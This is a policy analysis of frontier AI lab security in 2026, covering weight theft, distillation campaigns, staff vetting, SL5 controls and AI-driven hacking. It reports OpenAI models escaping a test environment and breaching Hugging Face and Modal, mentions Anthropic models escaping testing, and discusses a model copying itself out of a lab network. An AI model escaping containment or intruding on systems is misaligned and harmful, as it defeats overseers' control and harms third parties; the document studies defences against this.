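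The July incident at OpenAI drew far more attention. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried it out (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #78*, 2026). OpenAI had been testing some of its most advanced models in a controlled environment (CNA, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*, 2026). The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an AI agent can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Two models got out of the environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

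Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, according to Paubox's *OpenAI says its AI agent drove Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI said the models were trying to solve the test, not to cause wider harm. A week later, the chief technology officer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, confirmed that the same agent had compromised an account there (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms*). Hiscott and Hendrycks also described Anthropic models that had escaped internal testing and hacked companies.

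Nobody stole anything from OpenAI, so the incident differs from the thefts in the scenarios, but it is relevant to whether a lab can protect its model weights. If a model can reach the internet from a test environment, a thief inside the lab's research network might use a similar path to send files out. OpenAI's technical report on the incident set out plans for tighter network and access protections across its research systems, stronger confinement of running code, regular automated security tests and better monitoring. Several of these measures would also make theft harder. OpenAI adopted them voluntarily and can revise them at its own discretion.

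The FBI declined to comment, Combs (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran put forward the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a dangerous model. The incident probably explains the bill's timing and publicity better than its contents, since two days is very little time to draft such a bill and Congress was already working on the subject. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) noted that Moran had introduced a bill on incident reporting in June and that two other members had published a broader plan for advanced AI less than two months earlier.

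### A warning about distillation

In September 2026 the US government made its most direct public accusation that Chinese companies were distilling American models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

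According to the agencies, the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. They also sent requests through cloud providers, resellers that remove information about the user, and a grey market of proxy services known as "transfer stations", which get around the labs' geographic restrictions. When a lab blocked one route, software automatically switched to another. The companies used some requests to try to extract a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer, which helps train another model to reason. They also checked the quality of the answers in case a lab was deliberately giving them bad ones.

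Distillation is a different security problem from the theft of a file. A billion tokens is about 750 million words, or a few gigabytes of text, whereas Dean put a model's weights at about two terabytes. Capping the traffic out of a data centre, which is OpenBrain's main defence after the theft in *AI 2027*, would hardly slow distillation, because the model's answers leave as part of the lab's normal business. A lab would have to identify its customers better and notice suspicious patterns among them. But distillation works only on models that outsiders can query, so it would not have given China an unreleased model like Agent-2.

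The accusation is also limited. The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique, and said the campaigns breached the labs' terms of use. They thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but did not say that it ordered them. They also called distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy, but people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters in November that it was one factor among several in China's progress.

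The agencies recommended defences to the labs but did not require any. Their advisory came almost two years after the activity began, and more than a year and a half after OpenAI publicly accused DeepSeek of it.

### Why no breach has produced a requirement

One reason is that no theft as serious as the one in the scenarios has become public. The hacker who broke into OpenAI took conversations, and Ding took plans for computing infrastructure. Neither theft gave a foreign state a working copy of the world's best model. The scenarios describe what happens after a theft of that kind, so a mild response to much smaller ones doesn't show that they are wrong.

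The public record is a bad guide to how often labs lose models or secrets. In five of the seven cases in the table, someone other than the affected lab was the first to disclose the incident publicly. OpenAI's forum breach stayed out of the news for more than a year, and Ding had finished uploading files almost a year before prosecutors charged him. These cases were also easier to detect. The judge described Ding as a clumsy thief, and a capable intelligence service should be much better at hiding its work. Harris and Harris claim that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. That could be true and these cases would look the same.

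The distillation campaigns, however, are modest evidence that the six companies did not have the weights of the models they were querying. A company with the weights of Claude or GPT could run the model on its own chips and collect as many answers as its computing power allowed, without buying subscriptions or risking blocked accounts. The six companies apparently went to considerable trouble to get answers through proxies instead. The campaigns are weaker evidence about Chinese intelligence, which might hold a copy without sharing it, and about secrets, which would still be useful to a company that was distilling.

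Officials also chose prosecutions, which punish the employee who steals, and sanctions, which punish the company that benefits. Both treat the lab as the victim. This has a practical justification, because the government often needs the lab's help to learn what happened, as it did with Google, and a lab that expects a penalty for being robbed has a reason to keep quiet. But leniency doesn't reliably lead labs to come forward, since OpenAI faced no obvious penalty in 2023 and still did not report its breach to the FBI.

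These tools are also slow. About 22 months passed between Ding's first uploads and his indictment, and another 22 before the verdict. The government then failed to convince the judge that Ding, who had written of helping China, was knowingly helping its government. A president who wants to put staff inside a lab would not need to prove espionage beyond reasonable doubt, and the State Department sanctioned Ding's company two months after the acquittal. The case shows how hard it is to attribute a theft in public, but it does not show that officials would wait for such proof before acting.

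Officials have moved fastest out of fear of what the models can do. *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes how public debate after the Hugging Face attack centred on models breaking out of containment. Politico's list of shutdown triggers in the Kill Switch Act includes an AI concealing its abilities, escaping human control, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, but not the theft of a model. Arguing for the bill, Lieu warned that powerful systems can "go rogue" and cited the Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic's models. The binding order that the government imposed on a lab in June did not follow a theft either.

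Fear of capabilities explains the difference in speed better than the lack of a serious theft does, but the two are hard to separate because the thefts at OpenAI and Google date from 2022 and 2023, when the best models could not do the kind of hacking that alarmed officials in 2026. Washington has not yet had to respond to the confirmed theft of a model it already considered dangerous. It would probably respond much more strongly than it did to Ding's theft, since Lutnick defended the June order by citing the danger of foreign military intelligence using Anthropic's models. But an order that restricts a lab's users would not affect a copy already in China. To prevent a second theft, officials would have to change how the lab protects its staff, buildings and networks.

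## Clearing and vetting lab staff

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has two months to get security clearances for everyone who works on its models. In 2026, contractors' employees waited about eight months on average for a Top Secret clearance, and those who were not US citizens could not get one.

### How a clearance works

The government grants personnel clearances to people and facility clearances to companies for access to classified information, according to *Security Clearance Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers.

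Before a lab's employees can get security clearances, the company needs classified work from a federal agency, which sponsors it for a facility clearance. The company signs a security agreement with the Defense Department and agrees to follow the federal rules for contractors, as in FISWG's *Standard Practice Procedures*, a sample manual for such companies. The government also checks whether foreign owners could influence the company, and clears its senior managers. After that, an employee's clearance depends on the terms of the contract, according to the Department of Energy's *Comprehensive Security Briefing*. A lab with no classified work therefore has no ordinary way to get its researchers cleared. OpenBrain has a defense contract, but the Pentagon would still have to treat work on the models as a reason for clearing people.

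The employee fills in the SF-86, a long form that asks about relatives, foreign contacts, money and past drug use, among other things. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) investigates the answers, and an adjudicator decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Only US citizens are eligible for a clearance. A non-citizen with rare skills can occasionally get limited access to material up to the Secret level, but this exception is for individuals and could not cover a research department.

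The government used to reinvestigate cleared people every few years. It now relies on continuous vetting, in which automated systems check criminal, financial and terrorism records and alert security staff to anything new. ClearanceJobs reported in 2026 that about 984,000 contractor employees were enrolled. These systems spot problems quickly, but resolving them may take longer. The number of alerts awaiting further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026, according to *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), published by the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees vetting. An unresolved alert can stop an employee from moving to a new programme.

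### Could a lab meet the two-month deadline?

Official figures for processing times vary widely because they cover different people and different parts of the process.

| What the figure covers | Quarter of fiscal year 2026 | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor employees, whole process, all cases | Third | 243 days | 197 days |
| Contractor employees, whole process, fastest 90% | First | 227 days | 156 days |
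| All applicants, whole process | First | 205 days | 92 days |
| All applicants, investigation only, fastest 90% | Third | 60 days | 40 days |

The contractor figures, which are the ones that apply to a lab, come from DCSA through ClearanceJobs and its earlier *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026). ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026) points out that the averages for all applicants include a very large number of military recruits. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* notes that the council changed its Secret figure for the first quarter from 104 days to 92 without explanation. The rise from 227 to 243 days does not prove that the process slowed down, because DCSA switched from reporting the fastest 90% of cases to reporting all of them.

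The average Top Secret case takes 243 days, four times as long as the scenario allows. The investigation takes 97 of those days and the adjudicator's decision takes 126, so the decision alone would exceed that limit.

However, the scenario's clearances are expedited, and they cover few people by DCSA's standards. Dean expected about 2,000 employees to have access to a leading lab's important secrets through 2026. DCSA had more than 152,000 investigations pending in the third quarter, so 2,000 more would add just over 1%. A president who put the lab's staff at the front of every queue could save months. But even the fastest 90% of investigations at the level that includes Top Secret averaged 60 days, which would take up all the time before the deadline before anyone decided whether to grant a clearance.

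Workers can start sooner on a preliminary determination, which rests on a clean form, fingerprints and a few productive record checks while the full investigation continues. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of workers start this way, though the estimate is rough because only about half of agencies had supplied data the previous quarter. The government's target for most high-risk positions is 45 days, by the end of fiscal year 2028. If a preliminary approval counted, OpenBrain could plausibly clear most of the citizens on its staff in two months. But quick checks mainly catch people with something on their record, and a foreign service would try to choose or prepare a spy with a clean record.

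None of this helps non-citizen employees, and labs probably have many. Lawfare reports that roughly 70% of college-educated tech workers in Silicon Valley were born abroad, and that non-citizens earn most US doctorates in AI-related fields. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, all 11 researchers it named were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025).

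Most of these figures are based on birthplace, and many immigrants have become citizens, so the figures overstate the share of people the citizenship rule would exclude, though that share is still likely to be substantial. LawAI, which studied how the government could bring in AI experts during a crisis, identified the exclusion of non-citizens as one of the main barriers. If a quarter of the 2,000 people in Dean's estimate were not citizens, 500 would lose their access however fast DCSA worked. In *AI 2027*, "some non-Americans" lose their roles, which probably understates the disruption.

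### What a lab can do on its own

The most detailed private substitute is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the SL5 Task Force's draft standard for reaching RAND's top security level. The standard assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels (SenL), based on its access to the most capable models and the systems that protect them. Each level carries the obligations of the levels below it and adds more.

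| Level | Checks | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Private version of the SF-86; periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Private SF-86; closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the employee and with references | Two-person approval; giving notice of travel |
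| SenL-5, for people entrusted with model weights | Same interviews; intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Special handling rules; restrictions after leaving the company |

The lab repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, and also when someone moves to a more sensitive job or monitoring turns up something worrying. New staff can get provisional access before vetting ends, but only with extra safeguards.

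The draft also restricts what vetted staff can do. Two authorised people must approve sensitive operations on protected models or their encryption keys, and at least one person taking part in any operation on the weights must hold SenL-5. In the most secure areas, two authorised people must be present at all times, and anyone below SenL-5 needs an escort, who logs what they do.

Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearance, but they doubt that it is strong enough. The first open question in the draft is whether private vetting can suffice at SL5. They say labs may need classified contracts, shared government information or new legal authority. The SL5 Task Force's *PS-3 Personnel Screening*, a later preview of the screening rule, describes a formal government partnership as the path with the strongest assurance. The private levels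 are for labs that have to manage without one.

The government's main advantage in vetting staff is its records. A lab can call an applicant's former colleagues and buy a commercial background check, but it cannot search intelligence files for contacts with a foreign spy agency. A lab is also more limited than the government in what it may ask. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) notes that California, for example, bars employers from asking about criminal history on an initial job application.

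Someone who steals a lab's secrets can already go to prison for trade-secret theft, as Linwei Ding's case shows. The laws on classified information carry harsher punishments, but they protect a training method only if the method itself is classified. Giving a researcher a clearance doesn't make the researcher's own work classified, and the government can normally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls.

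### How many spies would be left

Dean's forecast can be used to compare better vetting with giving fewer people access. He assumes that at first about 0.5% of the US lab's employees with privileged access are leaking to the other side, as spies or under coercion, and that this rate peaks at 1% in 2026. The starting rate is roughly the same as among the 1,000 most important staff of the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme. In 2027, as AI takes over more of the research, the number of people with access falls from 2,000 to 200 and then to around 100.

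If each of *n* people independently has a chance *p* of being a spy, the chance that at least one of them is a spy is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| People with access | Expected number of spies | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 to 20 | More than 99.9% |
| 200 | 1 to 2 | 63% to 87% |
| 100 | 0.5 to 1 | 39% to 63% |

Halving the number of people with access has almost exactly the same effect as catching half the spies among them. Cutting access from 2,000 people to 200 is therefore about as useful as vetting that catches nine spies in ten. There is little reason to expect vetting to work that well. The Manhattan Project investigated its staff too, so the spy rate that Dean took from it already includes spies who passed vetting.

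Having fewer insiders also makes vetting easier. To bring the chance of having any spy down to 10%, a lab with 2,000 insiders would have to catch about 99% of its spies, while a lab with 100 would have to catch between 79% and 89%. That is still very hard, so restricting access isn't enough for a lab that needs to be confident it has no spies.

The independence assumption fails if one spy recruits colleagues. For the same average rate, more labs would then have no spy, but a lab with one would probably have several. Shrinking the circle could also raise the rate of spies, because a foreign service would concentrate on the few people still worth recruiting. Dean assumed that this extra effort and the tighter security would roughly cancel out. If the extra effort had the larger effect, the table would understate the risk for smaller circles.

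Two-person rules help even when a spy remains. Under the same assumptions, the chance that two randomly chosen colleagues are both spies is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 40,000, although an intelligence service with two agents would try to get them on the same shift. The rules protect weights much better than secrets, because a researcher who has memorised a training method needs nobody's approval to repeat it. The main way to protect secrets is to let fewer people know them. Dean expected the last spy in the US lab to lose access when the number of people with access fell to 100.

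### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Labs and officials took much smaller steps than those in the scenario's contract. Some companies already had cleared staff. Mitch and colleagues noted in 2025 that Google handled classified data, while newer labs might lack the facilities to do so. In March 2025 Anthropic asked the White House for faster clearances for AI professionals, mainly so that companies and agencies could exchange sensitive information. Clearing a few security staff lets them read classified warnings about Chinese hackers, but it does not vet the hundreds of researchers who work with the models.

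For those researchers, the labs relied on their own measures. Mitch and colleagues found reports that some labs had begun vetting staff to prevent theft, but few details were public. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that access to its model weights required approval from two people. That summer the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had restricted knowledge of new algorithms to the staff working on them. Security executives from both companies contributed to the SL5 draft, though according to its acknowledgements this does not imply endorsement.

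Mitch and colleagues set out three ways for the government to help with vetting:

- DCSA could clear lab employees whose work is of national interest even without a federal contract. This would cover only citizens.
- DCSA could run selected checks, such as for links to foreign intelligence services, and leave the employment decision to the lab. This might include foreign nationals but would need new legal authority.
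- Labs could submit names to an agency, which would check them against security databases and return a pass or a fail.

Submitting staff names to the government for vetting has precedents in other industries. Port workers go through identity, criminal and terrorism checks. Chemical plants once had to screen staff against the government's terrorist watchlist, and that programme found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. A terrorist watchlist would be unlikely to identify someone recruited by a Chinese intelligence officer, so screening lab staff would require counterintelligence records, which agencies guard more closely.

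The government's most forceful step affecting staff in 2026 concerned nationality. The Commerce Department's June order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond* described fears of a wider crackdown on foreign AI talent.

### Objections to clearing everyone

The rules on citizenship and past drug use could deprive the labs of people they need. Immigrants founded or co-founded 25 of the 42 US companies on Forbes' 2025 list of leading AI start-ups, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to IFP's *Immigrant founders are making the United States the global leader in AI* (2025). LawAI warned that the drug standards could disqualify or deter experts, especially in Silicon Valley, and suggested considering a shorter period of past use or granting more waivers.

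Losing researchers can also harm security. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Chinese researchers abroad have a better reason to return than they had five or ten years ago, because Chinese companies and universities have caught up quickly in frontier research. A researcher who loses their job because of a clearance rule still remembers how the lab trains its models. Under a blanket rule, people who had never intended to spy could therefore take some of the lab's secrets to China. A lab could reduce this risk by moving non-citizens to less sensitive work instead of dismissing them, but it would lose much of their contribution.

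Excluding people by origin is also a poor way to find spies. The last spy in *AI 2027* is not a Chinese national, which undercuts the assumption that removing foreigners makes a lab safe. American law generally stops employers from rejecting permanent residents for not being citizens, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires citizenship. A clearance requirement in a government contract would therefore let a lab exclude people it could not otherwise lawfully reject. The case for checking foreign contacts is stronger, because staff could be coerced through relatives abroad, but those checks require judging people individually.

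Even careful checks will wrongly flag people. Suppose 10 to 20 of a lab's 2,000 employees are spies, and a test catches all of them but also flags 5% of the innocent employees. It would wrongly flag about 100 people. If the lab dismissed everyone flagged, it would lose many more loyal staff than spies. Investigating each flag would be fairer but slower. Mitch and colleagues raise the same problem with government databases, which can be incomplete or out of date. They add that checks for espionage and terrorism may miss employees who are careless or short of money.

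*AI 2027* also has OpenBrain remove AI safety sympathisers as potential whistleblowers, regardless of whether they would help China. Vetting makes this easier, since it relies on confidential judgements about character and reliability that an employee may struggle to challenge. Such removals could keep the public from learning about dangers, since in the scenario it takes a whistleblower's leak to reveal the danger from OpenBrain's newest model. Clearance rules could reduce this risk by limiting the grounds for refusal, giving employees an independent appeal and protecting reports to cleared officials outside the company. The contract in the scenario has none of these protections.

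## Securing buildings, networks and chips

Vetting cannot guarantee that a lab employs no spies, so its buildings, networks and hardware have to limit what an insider can take and stop attackers working from outside. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard (Thiergart et al., March 2026) sets out a design for this. The standard is voluntary, and the draft covers only measures that a lab must start years in advance.

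They had in mind a lab close to fully automating AI research. At that stage, they argue, a model's value comes more from speeding up the lab's own work than from serving customers, so the lab can take it off the internet and still get most of its value. A lab that depends on subscription revenue could not apply much of the design to the model it sells.

### The network and its enclaves

Under the draft, the lab develops, trains and internally runs its protected models on a network with no outside connections. This air gap leaves remote hackers no direct path in. The network can still cover several sites, such as a San Francisco office and a distant data centre, over encrypted links. Each link runs through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even this would withstand an attack by a state.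 Government agencies and their contractors can use devices that the NSA has certified to a higher standard, but a lab would need the government's cooperation to get them.

A lab also has to bring in training data and code from outside, and an attacker could plant material in them that corrupts a model during training or misdirects it later. Under the draft, the lab holds all incoming material in a separate staging area, where automated systems screen it and people review at least a sample of what the systems flag. This is one of the weakest parts of the design, because nobody knows how to detect planted material reliably. Thiergart and colleagues call the best available defences insufficient against a sophisticated attacker.

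The network contains weight enclaves, which hold the weights and the systems that have to read them, such as those for training and running the model. An enclave runs only software that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed, and researchers cannot write and run code there interactively. Access to the wider network therefore does not give an intruder or disloyal employee the weights.

The enclaves would make it hard to train one model across several data centres. Each enclave has to be in a single building, and no network may connect two of them directly, so staff would have to carry any large transfer between them on encrypted drives. Training across sites might become impossible, because it normally involves frequent exchanges of large updates. Thiergart and colleagues suggest synchronising the sites once a day by physical delivery, but they call this speculative, and it would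 probably slow research.

### A cap on outgoing data

Researchers have to see the model's answers, so some data must leave the enclave. The draft puts a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. The limit is meant to protect the weights even if an attacker has defeated the other defences undetected. This approach depends on the weights being much larger than the output the lab needs.

Thiergart and colleagues leave the exact limit open, since it depends on the size of the weights and on how long the lab wants to hold out:

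maximum rate = size of the weights ÷ time

Take a 3-terabyte model and two months, which is the period Dean used in his definition of a security level:

- 60 days × 86,400 seconds a day = 5,184,000 seconds
- 3,000,000 megabytes ÷ 5,184,000 seconds ≈ 0.58 megabytes per second

To make copying the model take at least two months, the lab must keep its total unmonitored outflow across all exits below about 0.6 megabytes per second. If ten exits each had that limit, copying would take six days. For a 10-terabyte model, the size of Agent-3 in *AI 2027*, the total limit would be about 1.9 megabytes per second, and for a 1-terabyte model it would be about 0.2.

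Ordinary use can easily exceed these rates. The examples below assume about four bytes of text per token and use illustrative numbers of users and agents.

| Use of the model | Text leaving per day | Average rate | Share of the 0.58 MB/s cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million customers, each receiving 2,000 tokens a day | 800 GB | 9.3 MB/s | 16 times the cap |
| 10,000 internal AI agents, each writing 50 tokens a second | 173 GB | 2 MB/s | 3.5 times the cap |
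| The same agents, if only a tenth of their text leaves the enclave | 17 GB | 0.2 MB/s | About a third |

In the first case, normal business sends out as much data as the whole model every four days. The lab could exempt checked answers from the cap, but it would then have to check about 94% of the traffic reliably. With a billion customers, the figure would be more than 99%. The protection would also depend on the checking, whereas the purpose of a hardware cap is to work when detection fails. Compressing the text would help, but probably not by a factor of 16.

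The third case is closer to the proposal by Thiergart and colleagues, who suggest removing the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, combining results, and sending out only a high-level plan for less capable models to carry out. A lab could do this much more easily for internal research than for a public chatbot. It could therefore tightly cap the outflow from an unreleased model for months and then have to loosen the cap on the day it starts selling the model.

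The cap does almost nothing for algorithmic secrets, since a kilobyte could leave in under two thousandths of a second.

### Rooms, chips and suppliers

The draft adapts its building rules from ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive on SCIFs. Anyone using a computer on the protected network must be inside a hardened area whose walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier. It generally has no windows, and soundproofing keeps people outside from overhearing. Staff enter through a pair of interlocking doors that stop anyone from following them in. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are not allowed inside.

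These rules are meant to prevent break-ins and eavesdropping, including eavesdropping on the faint radio signals that electronic equipment gives off. They call for radio shielding around the area and a second layer around the racks that hold protected models. The draft specifies 100 decibels of shielding for those racks, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion, but Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether a weaker specification would be enough.

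A bigger gap is that the lab would inspect itself. The government accredits a real SCIF, but the draft leaves that to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of such self-certification as an open question. A security officer whose chief executive is racing other labs has an obvious reason to approve a building early.

Inside the building, an attacker might take over a server or tap the cables between chips. The draft proposes keeping the weights encrypted until they are inside the AI chip. The chip decrypts them, does its calculations, and encrypts the results before the surrounding computer can read them. Chips also encrypt the data they send one another. Each chip has physical protection against tampering and a built-in key that it can use to prove it is genuine and running approved software.

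Commercial chips did not yet meet these requirements in March 2026. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips relied on the server's main processor to help isolate their memory and verify their code, so their protection depended on the rest of the machine. Commercial security designs also did not cover physical attacks on the chip. Existing systems could not rule out data leaks from a series of approved operations that were each harmless alone. A lab might solve that problem by running only larger blocks of code that it has verified as a whole. This would not require a chip maker's help, but it would make the lab's software more complicated.

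Other specialists consider this hardware unfinished. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields which projects mattered most. Confidential computing, the general name for protecting data while a chip uses it, ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI labs, but the rankings came from the outside participants.

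Someone who alters a chip during manufacturing could get around all these protections. The draft therefore tells labs to keep track of their suppliers, use more than one where they can, and examine critical parts with X-rays and electrical tests. It also tells them to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. Sampling works well for finding a design fault that every chip shares, but much less well for finding a few altered chips. If 10 chips in a delivery of 100,000 were altered, a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one of them. A government programme for trusted chip suppliers could help with some components, but private companies can use it only if they are doing government work.

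### Years to build, six months to activate

The SL5 Task Force wants labs to be capable of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and of activating it within six months of deciding to, after years of preparation. Chip makers have to include the security features before they finalise a design for manufacturing, so a lab can't wait until the chip is on sale to ask for them. Shielded buildings also take years to plan and construct, and a vetting programme needs time to build up. Other steps, such as approving and signing code or setting a first limit on outgoing data, should be quicker because they don't depend on new buildings or chips.

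Several RAND researchers reached a similar view in a proposal for the think tank IFP. They wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top-priority operation by a leading state, and that the country was years away from having one. They wanted the government to begin with small pilot sites that would run finished models but not train new ones. Full-scale, government-owned centres costing tens of billions of dollars would follow. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for high-security data centres.

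The lab in *AI 2027* reaches SL5 in December 2027. If the task force's dates are realistic, that is early even for a lab that started preparing in 2025 or 2026. A government that waited for a theft before acting could quickly add guards and reduce network connections, but it could not quickly get new chips or buildings.

### What the labs have promised

No leading lab's published policy in 2025 promised SL5. The five companies had these aims:

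| Company and date of policy | Aim for protecting weights | Attackers it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Withstand criminal groups, corporate spies and most other non-state attackers | States that specifically target the company; sophisticated insiders |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties; SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research | At SL2, criminal syndicates, insiders and leading state services |
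| OpenAI, April 2025 | Stronger controls for models with "High" or "Critical" capabilities | No class of attacker specified |
| Meta, February 2025 | Limit access to its most dangerous models and prevent theft where feasible and commercially practicable | No class of attacker specified |
| xAI, August 2025 | Prevent theft by a motivated non-state attacker | States |

The insider who helps Chinese intelligence in *AI 2027* falls outside Anthropic's aim on both counts. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders about a week before it first applied the standard to a model, Claude Opus 4. The exclusion covered people who had, or could request, lasting access to systems that process the weights. This clearly weakened the standard, because those employees are the best placed to steal the weights. The standard did introduce controls on outgoing data, so Anthropic had already started on one of the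 measures in the SL5 draft.

In its proposal, IFP criticised Google DeepMind for settling for SL2 at such a dangerous level of capability, and OpenAI for committing to no concrete security measures or benchmarks. OpenAI's April 2025 policy did require safeguards during development, as well as at release, for any model that reached "Critical". By November 2026, OpenAI's system card had rated both of its GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

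OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests of attempts to get around the model's cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse more requests from users the company considers high-risk. These safeguards affect people who use the model through OpenAI and would do little to stop someone who had stolen it.

Outside reviewers have given the labs' policies low marks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore came from companies not matching what a competitor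 had already promised.

Those scores cover all of risk management, not just security against theft. They are also based on companies' written policies, so a lab with strong security and a vague policy would score badly. The reviewers also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions. This may matter more here, because such wording makes it hard for an outsider to show that a company has broken a promise. Some commitments had also weakened over time without clear justification.

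### When the attacker is an AI model

RAND's security levels describe attackers by their number, skill, time and money. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests frontier models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports a result that makes those categories harder to use. The institute had told three OpenAI models to break into a simulated company network called Zero Energy. It spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute says that, unlike in its earlier tests, nobody had planted a way in.

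GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

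Progress was fast. No model had completed the institute's test on a small, weakly defended network with a planted weakness until April, when Claude Mythos Preview did. The institute had expected Zero Energy to last much longer.

Several of the test conditions made the task easier:

- The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not describe what an ordinary customer could do.
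- The network had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders and responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended, though no login details.
- The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems. It also had no real users, which removed some possible ways in.

The models had no internet access, and the institute regards the result as a minimum estimate of their abilities. The setup error makes the test less useful for judging whether a model can break in from outside. It may make the test more relevant to a frontier lab, because Thesis9 likens the starting point to that of an attacker who already has a foothold, and labs have to plan for insiders.

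Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggests that strong defences could still hold. In tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges graded hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of those in the top grade. The tests did not include the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

RAND's weakest attacker has up to $1,000 and several days. A median GPT-6.2 Astra run needs less money and time, yet it defeated a network that followed many standard defensive practices. RAND's $10,000 budget for a lone professional would pay for about 60 such runs, and its $1 million budget for a criminal syndicate would pay for nearly 6,000. A lab can no longer judge an attacker's skill by its money and staff. A lab that has tested its defences only against human professionals may not be safe from one professional with an unrestricted model.

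Unrestricted models are still hard to get. OpenAI offers its more permissive version only to approved security users, and monitors them. A foreign state could avoid these controls by building a comparable model or stealing one. Stealing one model with strong hacking skills could therefore make further thefts easier, both from the same lab and from others.

The models in the UK test found their way through computer systems, so the result matters most for a lab that relies on its software having no exploitable flaws. It should matter less for a lab that caps outgoing data in hardware or keeps its network disconnected from the outside, since finding another software flaw doesn't remove either protection. The test did not measure whether a model could get a large file out of a capped enclave or evade a team of human defenders.

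Labs can use the same models to find and fix their own weaknesses, but they may benefit more slowly than attackers. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. By late September, software makers had issued fixes at record rates, and no comparable rise in attacks had appeared.

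A lab also runs these models inside its own network, where they legitimately have access that an outside hacker would have to break in to get. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to copy itself out of the network as a kind of insider threat, and many of the defences against states would also work against it, but their March draft contains no measures designed specifically for this. Four months after that draft, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

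## Intelligence briefings and government security staff in the labs

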